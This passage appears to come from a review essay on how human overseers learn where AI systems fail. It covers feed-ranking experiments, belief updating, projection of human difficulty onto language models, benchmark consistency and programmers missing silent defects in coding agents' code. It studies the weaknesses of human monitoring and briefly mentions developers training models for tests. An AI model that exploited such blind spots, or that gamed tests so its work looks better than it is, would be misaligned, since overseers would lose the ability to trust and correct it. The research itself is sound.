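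- It is *aligned*: the algorithm applies the concept as the person would. A joke detector is poorly aligned for someone with a different sense of humour, and any algorithm is poorly aligned if it makes many mistakes.

The criteria correspond to three steps in using a mental model. A person has to notice what the machine responds to, form an idea of it that she can remember, and apply that idea to a new case to reach the same result as the machine.

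The researchers tested the theory on 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one algorithm, without being told how it worked. They practised predicting which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, and found out after each attempt whether they were right. Then they made more predictions without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

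Participants were right 85% of the time on average when an algorithm met all three criteria, and 54% of the time when it didn't. Their accuracy was 79.6% for the least predictable algorithm that met all the criteria and 61.6% for the most predictable of the others.

Popowski and colleagues also fitted a statistical model with a term for every combination of criteria. Its coefficients, converted into probabilities, estimate a typical participant's accuracy. These estimates differ slightly from the raw averages.

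| Criteria met | Example of what the algorithm ranks by | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Extreme toxicity | 89% |
| Available and compact | Likes, with random noise added | 58% |
| Compact and aligned | Commas as a share of all punctuation | 58% |
| Available and aligned | Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views | 53% |
| Aligned only | A formula for pronouns, word length and punctuation | 58% |
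| Compact only | Relevance to winter, loosely specified | 53% |
| Available only | A mixture of four conservative values | 49% |
| None | The pronoun formula, with random noise added | 48% |

Meeting two of the criteria was hardly better than meeting none. Computational complexity made little difference. Participants rarely worked out that an algorithm was counting commas, which takes only a very simple program, but they did well with one that used a large language model to rate the quality of the writing.

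Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked. According to Popowski and colleagues, 61% of those whose algorithm met all three criteria gave a description that matched it closely or completely, compared with under 1% of the rest. They count 125 such people in five conditions that should have had about 50 participants each, which suggests a figure nearer to half, but the contrast is large either way. People whose description matched completely were right 97.5% of the time, so the main difficulty was working out the algorithm rather than applying that knowledge.

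When people couldn't find the right explanation, they usually fell back on a familiar one. Among participants whose algorithm did not use likes, replies or other engagement, 44% believed it did. Others kept adding features as they got practice questions wrong, until they had a list such as views, retweets, date and whether the post mentioned Trump or Biden. They rarely said how the features combined, so almost no result could prove them wrong.

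Some people predicted well for the wrong reasons. In the feed ranked by likes, ranking by retweets would have given the same answer for every pair of posts the researchers compared. One participant scored 87% by putting shorter posts first, although her algorithm ranked by a ratio of likes, retweets and views. In all, 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time but gave a description that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm. A wrong idea like this predicts well until the feature the person relies on and those the algorithm uses no longer rank posts similarly. The trainee captain's belief about the 777's autothrottle was likewise correct on every approach before his last.

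"If and only if" is too strong for what the experiment can show. "Aligned" means that the person and the algorithm get the same result from the same concept, so anyone who has found the concept behind an aligned algorithm will predict its output correctly almost by definition. The more informative result is how often people found the concept within a 20-minute session when the theory predicted they would, and how rarely they found it in other cases. The researchers also decided for themselves which algorithms met which criteria, and deliberately picked clear cases. They acknowledge that the criteria are matters of degree in practice, with no obvious point at which a formula has too many parts.

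### Predicting behaviour and predicting errors

Participants in the feed experiment had to predict what an algorithm would do. An overseer mainly needs to predict when it will be wrong, and she can be very bad at this even if she predicts its behavior very well.

Suppose a filter removes abusive comments from a website, and a moderator agrees with its decision on 950 comments out of 1,000. If she predicts each decision by judging for herself whether the comment is abusive, she will be right 95% of the time. But she is then assuming that the filter is always right, so she will predict none of its 50 errors. Her discrimination, measured as in the earlier example of overseers A and B, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

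As such a system improves, an overseer can predict its behaviour more accurately, but this doesn't help her find its remaining errors. Popowski and colleagues write that predicting errors has "different requirements" and often demands some knowledge of how the system works inside, and that their theory would need to be extended to cover it.

One could extend the theory by applying its three criteria to the errors instead of the behaviour. Marvin's errors on small circles are available because the worker can see size and shape, compact because "small circle" is a single idea, and aligned because Marvin is wrong about every small circle. Two unrelated kinds of error would make the pattern less compact, and errors on both sides of the boundary would make it less aligned. A pattern that depended on something the worker couldn't see would not be available. This fits what Bansal and colleagues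 found seven years earlier, but neither group has tested the combined theory.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) suggests separating two questions: whether a tool's abilities match what people expected, and how clearly people can see what those abilities are. It points out that a calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic and useless at conversation, yet people have little trouble knowing when to use one. On this view, experience can teach people where a machine errs even if it doesn't fail where a person would, provided its failures follow a pattern they can notice.

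The errors of real language models may be harder to describe than Marvin's, and even a correct description may not be enough for people to anticipate them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested lessons on where a model fails. People became better at anticipating its failures in ten subject areas but worse in four, partly because it is hard to recognise which questions a description covers.

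### From one task to the next

Marvin performed only one task, but the same AI assistant may correct grammar and plan holidays, with very different success rates. Ideally, its user would estimate its success rate on each task separately.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people can learn where a machine errs. They gave 240 people three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI assistant: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten questions, and the order of the tasks varied. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI do it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was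 to get the next question right.

People carried their impressions of the AI from one task to the next. An estimate of its accuracy that was ten points higher at the end of one task went with an estimate three to four points higher at the start of the next. Suppose one person finishes the picture questions believing that the AI is right 85% of the time, and another finishes the grammar questions believing that it is right 40% of the time. If both move on to travel planning, the first person's starting estimate will be roughly 13 to 18 points higher than the second's.

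Some of this could be because certain people give high ratings to everything. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's starting estimates, as long as the analysis left out their stated beliefs. Since the researchers assigned the order of tasks at random, this suggests that experience on one task affects expectations on the next.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. If a new colleague writes badly, it is reasonable to trust her travel plans a little less. Whether a carry-over of three or four points in ten is too much depends on how strongly an AI's abilities on different tasks are correlated, which the participants had no way of knowing. Even if the carry-over is rational, an overseer who sees an agent do its frequent, easy jobs well will at first trust it too much on a job it does badly.

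Within each task, people changed their minds in the right direction but too slowly by the standard of Bayes' rule, which specifies how far evidence should change a belief. The version used here treats a person's starting estimate as if it came from a number of past cases. Suppose she expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen nine cases. One wrong answer should lower her estimate to 63%, the average over ten cases. If the AI gets only three of ten questions right, counting that one, her estimate should end at about 49%.

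Participants moved about half as far as this, so the person in the example would finish at around 59%, when the true rate was 30%. The researchers had asked each participant in advance how one right or wrong answer would change her belief, and used her reply to estimate how firmly she held it. People therefore fell short of a standard based on their own replies. But those replies were often inconsistent, and noise in the standard would by itself make people look slower to learn than they were.

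People acted on these estimates. Those who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often. Among people with the same opinion of the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability let it answer less often.

Anthis and colleagues also found that people reacted to how often an AI had failed, but found no measurable effect of which tasks it had failed. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference to the bids.

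A fall in the success rate from 90% to 50% should reduce the value of an attempt from 45 cents to 25, so a 6-cent drop in bids looks small. But participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and may have doubted their own ability as much as the tool's. Before bidding, they also saw a summary of the results that included the error rate, which may have drawn their attention away from the pattern.

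In other experiments, people seem to react too strongly to the latest result. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. In most conditions the adviser's reliability changed without warning, in one case between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. After each ship, the students estimated how likely the adviser was to be right about the next one. The adviser's most recent performance had a large effect on these estimates, which followed the changes in reliability but lagged behind and never quite caught up.

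The two findings may be compatible. Under Bayes' rule, each new case counts for less as the total grows. For the person with nine imaginary cases, the first real case has a weight of one tenth, but the fortieth has a weight of about one fiftieth. Suppose people instead always move one twentieth of the way towards the latest result, which is one of the simpler learning rules that Strickland and colleagues considered. They would then learn too slowly over the ten questions of Biswas and colleagues' tasks but react too strongly after 40 ships. This is a weakness when the machine never changes, because a few unlucky cases can outweigh a long record. But if the provider updates the machine every few months, an overseer who gave every past case equal weight would keep basing their trust on the old version's record.

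## What people expect of large language models

A flight management computer has a fixed set of modes, but people use the same large language model to summarise contracts, check sums and plan holidays, and nobody can test it on everything they might ask next. The model's overseer has to generalise from the successes and failures she has seen. People do this in fairly regular ways, largely by judging the model as they would judge a person, but even the models of late 2026 fail where a person wouldn't.

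### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people generalise from one of a model's answers to another the human generalisation function. It takes a question, the model's answer and a second question, and returns the probability a person then gives to the model answering the second question correctly.

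In an online survey, the researchers showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 such judgements.

For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and collected more of those. They then tested how well BERT could distinguish new pairs that changed estimates from those that didn't. BERT scored 0.81 on the measure of discrimination used earlier for overseers A and B, compared with 0.60 for a formula based only on whether the large language model's first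 answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

People's generalisations are regular enough for a program to predict, but they can still be wrong. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which no human student would find harder. Suppose a user has 100 arithmetic questions and 50 of each kind of calculus. She soon sees that the first model can do only arithmetic, so she gives it just those questions and gets 100 right answers. After seeing the second model do some multivariable calculus, she gives it all 200 questions and gets 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The second model is at least as good on every question, yet she is worse off with it if a wrong answer harms her more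 than a right one helps.

The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to simulate the users. A model scores higher when users are confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful of answers that turn out wrong. For users who rely on a model only when they are at least 99% sure it is right, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored highest of the eight for users with a 50% threshold and lowest for users with a 99% threshold.

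That reversal is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best-scoring model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. The score also divides by the weight of each model's own errors, so at that threshold GPT-4 got almost no credit for making fewer of them, and the result doesn't show that a cautious user would have done better with Alpaca. It does show that people would have given GPT-4 a roughly 60% chance of being right on questions it went on to get wrong, about the same as for much weaker models.

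The ranking is also out of date, since newer models have replaced all eight. But people still generalised in the 2026 experiment by Biswas and colleagues, carrying their opinion of an assistant from one task to the next. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that human intuitions about how AI generalises are still badly wrong. They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising simple chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but the positions were often illegal. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable, but would have checked that the positions made sense.

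### Human difficulty as a guide

People often misjudge large language models because they assume that what is hard for a person is hard for the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. The assumption works well for judging other people, since someone who can solve a hard sum can probably solve an easy one.

On 414 problems from an international school mathematics test, ChatGPT (version 3.5) got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success did not correlate with how many people failed a problem. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. Their expectations fell about half as steeply with difficulty as they did for a human test-taker, so they made some allowance for the machine being different. Their opinion of ChatGPT fell more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed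 a hard one, and rose more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

In another of their experiments, each participant chose 60 times between giving a problem to a person and giving it to the AI, and saw the result each time. People were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, but 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for both. They had seen it beat people on hard problems and apparently concluded that it was better at easy ones too.

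That share fell to 15% when the experimenters presented the same AI as a "black box", with no name and no simulated typing. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and the mistake led to only about 1.2 fewer right answers out of 20. The direction of the effect still matters for design, because most commercial assistants have a name and a conversational manner.

Projection can also make people trust a system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot that was usually right. These answers were all equally useless, but some were misunderstandings a person might have, such as explaining where to fit a car seat when the question was which one to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending baby food. People who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust in the chatbot, and 39% of them chose a link to it afterwards, compared with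 49% of the others.

People seem to project human preferences onto language models, as well as human ideas of which tasks are difficult. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a user. Their average predictions were much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, mistakes on simple diagrams put people off no more than mistakes on complex ones, which doesn't fit with projection. But those participants had seen ten results, whereas people in the mathematics experiment revised their opinion after one. Projection may be strongest when people have little other evidence, though neither study tested that.

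### Whether easy tasks are safe

If models never failed at easy tasks, an overseer could check only the harder ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a safe range of tasks in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and everyday jobs such as reformatting a list. They rated each item's difficulty by people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail it.

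Within each kind of task, the models did worse on items that people find harder, so human difficulty was somewhat useful for predicting their performance. But the models also failed at some of the easiest items, and GPT-4 improved on earlier versions mainly at medium and high difficulty. The closest thing to a safe range was in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether answers were correct. An area of work can still be safe if users notice the model's errors. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams met that standard. People can check an anagram in a few seconds, but they need a map and more time to check which city within 98 kilometres of Altea has the most people.

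All of these models are old, and the study left out any that used tools or extended reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests newer models on 544 short, easy questions that need no expertise, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

The remaining errors fall where a person would least expect them. The models did best on the mathematical and logical questions, where people did worst, and worst on the questions about pictures, where people did best. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. An overseer who chose which categories to check by how hard they seemed to her would often have checked the models' strongest categories first.

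These three sets of results seem to disagree about whether models make more errors on questions that people find harder. They did in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but difficulty was irrelevant in the school mathematics problems, and the relationship was reversed in Google's test. This is probably partly because Zhou and colleagues compared long sums with short sums, while Kelly and colleagues compared counting objects with deduction. Human difficulty may predict errors fairly well within one kind of task but badly between kinds. The Google researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so their test shows where models are weak but can't show how often they fail at everyday requests.

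### What readers can infer from the wording

A person who doubts her own sense of difficulty might go by how sure an answer sounds, since a colleague who isn't certain usually says so. The early models that Zhou and colleagues tested often failed to give an answer, which at least alerted the user. After developers trained models to be more helpful, plausible wrong answers largely replaced these non-answers. Non-answers also didn't become reliably more common as questions got harder.

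Kelly and colleagues recorded how often a model's text expressed doubt or offered an alternative when the model failed. Text from Anthropic's models did so in 39% of failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second AI judge found hedging in only 26% of failures by Anthropic's models, but the companies ranked in the same order. OpenAI's best model made the fewest errors, but text from the company's models would have given readers almost no warning when they failed.

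The researchers didn't record how often models hedge when they are right, so more hedging may not be more informative. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, gets 70 wrong and hedges on 27 of those. If it hedges on the same proportion of its right answers, 7% of answers are wrong with or without a hedge. If it hedges on only 5% of its right answers, more than a third of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the others. A user can't tell which kind of model she has from the hedged errors she notices. Trusting an answer because it is unhedged is just as risky, since a plain, fluent statement may reflect the style a company trained into its model rather than an estimate of the chance of being right.

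### What a published score leaves out

Overseers who don't trust their own impressions can turn to published test results, but the Google benchmark shows that a single percentage can leave out how consistently a model performs. Its questions come in groups of four close variants. On the strictest measure, a model passes a group only if it gets all four variants right in all four counted tries. The five models that averaged about 97% on single tries passed an average of 86% of the groups by this measure.

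If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because a model tends to fail the same question repeatedly. Repeated errors are easier for an overseer to learn than random ones, but failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake in a group of four variants, it usually made mistakes on only one and got the other three right every time. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and there were very few errors on the other three.

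People generalise most readily from similar questions, but here similarity was a poor predictor of whether the model would answer correctly. An overseer who sees a model miscount the keys in one photograph will expect it to miscount them in the next, and will usually be wrong. If she sees it count correctly three times, she will expect it to succeed the fourth time, which is a more dangerous mistake.

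Small differences between models on single tries also grew on the strict measure, which takes consistency into account. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. Refusals to answer explain a little of that gap.

A high score can also come from tasks unlike the work a model will be given. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains an index combining many benchmarks, tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on the staff tasks.

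The order was reversed on Google's easy questions, where GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92% of the groups on the strict measure and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 74%. An employer who had seen only the index would have treated the two models as interchangeable, and one who had seen only the Google benchmark would have picked GPT-6.2 Astra, which did worse at Epoch's work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) attributes such gaps partly to benchmarks favouring tasks that are easy to grade, and to developers sometimes training models for the test. Epoch's own result also deserves some caution. Its October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and if the later round was about as small, doing much better on two tasks could account for most of a 17-point lead. An overseer in another line of work should conclude that tied scores don't mean equal competence, but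 shouldn't assume that the same model would do better at her job.

Scores for long tasks need similar care. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic's Mythos can complete half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours. Recent models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time, which for Mythos means tasks of a little over three hours. Someone who remembers "16 hours" as what the model can do overlooks that it fails half of the tasks of that length.

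After using Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's unevenness was no longer a matter of simple errors, "which makes it harder to describe". The Google results suggest that simple errors persist, at least with pictures. But he is probably right about the kind of work he does with it, and an overseer needs the description he finds hard to write.

### Profiles of capability and reliability

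Some researchers have tried to base such a description on measurements. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares a test score to the share of high jumps an athlete has cleared. We learn little from her clearing 85% of them unless we also know how high the bars were, but if we know she can clear two metres, we can predict the result at any height.

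Researchers defined 18 basic capabilities, such as working memory and understanding other people's intentions, and described six levels of demand for each. A language model used these descriptions to label thousands of existing test questions, so that a system's results show the level at which it begins to fail on each capability. The researchers profiled six AI systems this way and asked 410 employees in six fields to rate how important each capability is to their work. The systems' results varied more between capabilities than between model families, which suggests that an overseer gains more from knowing what a task demands than from knowing which company made the model.

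This division of labour is sensible because employees know what their own work requires but are poor judges of what an unfamiliar machine can do. When a new model comes out, somebody can repeat the measurement without asking the employees anything.

But the employees rate how important each ability is, not the level of it that a task requires. Suppose working memory has 80% of the weight in a job and reading images has 20%. System X is at level 4 for memory and level 2 for images, and system Y is at level 3 for both. X has the higher weighted average, 3.6 against 3.0, but if the job includes scanned forms that need level 3 image reading, X will fail on all of them. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and recommend the profiles for choosing which uses to try out, not as a replacement for the trial.

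A profile of capability also doesn't show whether a system behaves consistently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately, along with how well agents cope with reworded instructions, how predictable their failures are and how much harm they do. Suppose two agents each succeed at 80% of their work, but one always fails at the same 20 tasks out of 100 and the other fails at every task one time in five. An overseer might learn the first agent's error boundary, but can't learn which tasks the second will fail at, because it is equally likely to fail at any of them.

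Their consistency score separates the two by doubling the agent's success rate on each task, subtracting one and squaring the result. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. A high score doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the pattern, because the tasks an agent always fails at may have nothing visible in common.

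Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on simulated customer service and on research tasks that involve browsing the web. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but consistency rose only a little. After every task, they also asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration of these ratings improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved in customer service but not in the research tasks, and some of the newest models did worse. An agent that is well calibrated but discriminates poorly has the same weakness as overseer A in the earlier example. The evidence comes from only two sets of tasks, and the customer service set had just 26.

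### Consulting a profile during the work

An overseer may not need to carry an accurate picture of a model in her head if she can look up a measured profile of it. A written profile doesn't fade the way drivers' knowledge of rare limits does, and a provider can replace it with each update. For deciding which jobs to give a model, using a profile seems clearly better than relying on impressions, because whoever decides has time to read and is deciding about a whole type of task.

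A profile of an agent's competence helps less once the work is under way, because the overseer must recognise which entry applies to the case in front of her. In the experiment on teaching people a model's errors, participants who had studied descriptions of its weak spots often couldn't tell which questions the descriptions covered. The overseer must also suspect that she needs to consult the profile. Boeing's manual contained the right note about the autothrottle, but the trainee on Asiana Flight 214 would have had no reason to open it, because he thought he already knew how the autothrottle worked.

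Some entries are easy to apply. Anyone can see whether a question includes a picture, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to misreading one. Pictures appear in 58% of their questions, so an overseer who checked only those questions would find at least 73% of the errors, compared with 58% for a random selection of the same size. The gain is modest. Finer entries would save more checking, but it is harder to tell when they apply.

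A program, rather than the overseer, could compare each case with the profile and send the doubtful ones to a person. Mineault and colleagues note that researchers have made good progress with systems that predict whether another AI system will succeed at a task. With such a predictor, the overseer would no longer need to know where the model fails, but she would need to know how many failures the predictor misses. She could estimate that by checking a random sample of the cases it had passed.

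## Programmers overseeing coding agents

Programmers seem better placed than most people to learn where an AI agent goes wrong, because they can read and run its code. Yet in a 2026 experiment, they missed most of the errors that no check or warning revealed, and usually felt confident when they missed one. Missed errors distort a programmer's mental model of the agent, because she counts each one as a success.

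### What the agent does and what the programmer sees

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading and editing files and running commands. If a programmer asks one to add refunds to a gym's billing program, it searches for the relevant files, edits them, runs the program's tests and uses any error messages to try again. It hands control back when it has finished or has a question, and the programmer can interrupt it at any time.

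Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change.

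The programmer can usually see a plan, a list of actions, some of the model's written reasoning, the test results, a summary, and a comparison of the old and new code. The plan and the summary are the easiest to read, but they may describe the work wrongly. To find out whether the code is right, she has to read it or test it.

### Thirty-six programmers and a flawed agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct for one task. For another, it was visibly wrong, failing the automatic checks with a comment that explained why. For the third, it contained a silent defect, an error that no failed check or warning reveals.

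Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
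| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Uses a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Show each machine's current status | Uses the first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves out members who attended another class too | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
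| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the finished work met every requirement. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had missed the defect or failed to fix it. Average confidence was only about 0.2 points higher when they had fixed the defect. The ratings aren't probabilities, and because they cover the participant's own checking as well as the agent's work, they don't directly measure what participants thought of the agent. Still, confidence was a very poor guide to which work was safe to hand in.

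Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, so few failed for lack of checking, but the extra checks were often the wrong ones.

| What happened in the unsuccessful cases | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
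| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code, would not necessarily expose the refund error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen it at once, because the total should have been zero. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they produced evidence of it, but they had more trouble working out what to test.

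More skilled programmers fixed a larger share of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### How missed errors mislead the overseer

The assembly-line workers who learned where the adviser Marvin went wrong saw the right answer after every decision. A programmer gets no such feedback when a coding agent introduces a silent defect, so the agent's record looks better to her than it is. She may also misjudge where the agent is weak.

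Suppose an agent leaves a silent defect in one in five of its billing jobs and one in five of its room-booking jobs, and its overseer detects each kind of defect as often as the participants fixed it. She will notice errors in 15% of the billing jobs but in fewer than 2% of the booking jobs. She will reasonably conclude that the agent is much better at bookings and check those jobs less, even though she misses almost all the errors in them. More experience of the same kind will make her surer. Some errors will surface later, perhaps when a customer complains, but she may not connect them with a job the agent did months before.

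This may be one reason experience with agents didn't help in the experiment. Another is that the researchers planted the errors, so knowing where real agents tend to fail would have been little help in finding them.

### What feedback and visible failures changed

After the first round, participants saw the results for their three solutions. Their success with silent defects rose from 27.8% to 51.4% in the second round. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better and understood the results better. The share who recognised the defect through a relevant test rose from 31% to 54%.

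Average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. It was more justified in the second round only because the work had improved, and participants were no better at judging when they had missed something.

The feedback may not account for all of the improvement, because every participant received it and had also had more practice by the second round. One participant said that failing a task had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". That is a lesson about the experiment, and it may not carry over to work with a real agent.

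Overall, a visible failure made no difference to how often participants fixed silent defects. They fixed 38.9% of those that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. The timing seemed to matter, though. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people look harder until a success reassures them, but that doesn't quite explain the numbers. If the extra care had worn off, the success rate should have returned to about 39%, or four of the eleven defects, but participants fixed only one. The researchers call the result suggestive, which seems right, because all eleven cases came from the same six people and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, although the gap remained when they adjusted for difficulty.

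The experiment also differs from ordinary work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Two thirds of the agent's first versions were wrong, which should have made participants suspicious. But the tasks took only minutes and nobody would use the finished code, and one participant admitted to checking less for that reason.

### The shortcuts working developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee agents in their jobs. The findings are therefore based on what developers said they did. Twelve of the developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable than they are now.

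Much of the oversight happened before the agent started. Developers listed files it must never delete, worked out a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones that were easier to check. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often with the help of four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had actually done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
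- They skimmed the code, summaries and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they knew little about.

Each shortcut saves time, and most are reasonable for small jobs with little at stake. But silent defects, by definition, pass the tests. One developer said of the steps between the plan and the result, "I don't care what it does in between," but a sound plan can still lead to a defective result if the agent departs from it or makes a mistake in carrying it out.

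Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the riskiest of the four, because developers then rely on it most where they are least able to catch its errors. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed only one silent defect in six.

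Another developer gave the same job to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This works if the agents' errors are independent, because two agents that are each wrong 10% of the time will then both be wrong only 1% of the time. But if they fail on the same jobs, their agreement adds no evidence that they are right, and Google's benchmark showed that different language models can share a weakness.

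The developers had beliefs about the agents' competence. One said an agent starts doing "random things" after half an hour to an hour on the same job. Another relied on a sense of what the agent usually gets right and wrong. Such beliefs are the start of a useful mental model, but the study did not test whether they were true.

One developer avoided shortcuts, reading and approving every line of important code because colleagues would rely on him or her to explain it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers commented more and a larger share of changes needed revision. Review evidently hasn't become a formality at these firms. But the records don't measure how many errors the reviewers missed, and reviews may have taken longer because the agents' code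 was worse.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Programmers can overlook an agent's errors, and they can also misjudge whether it saves them time. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. According to the summary Willison quotes on his weblog, the developers believed afterwards that AI had reduced their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

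The slowdown has probably ended. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for ten developers from the first trial and 4% for 47 new ones. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. The real saving was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI.

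The second trial also suggests that developers can tell to some extent where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. They made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. They may still have estimated the average speed-up poorly.

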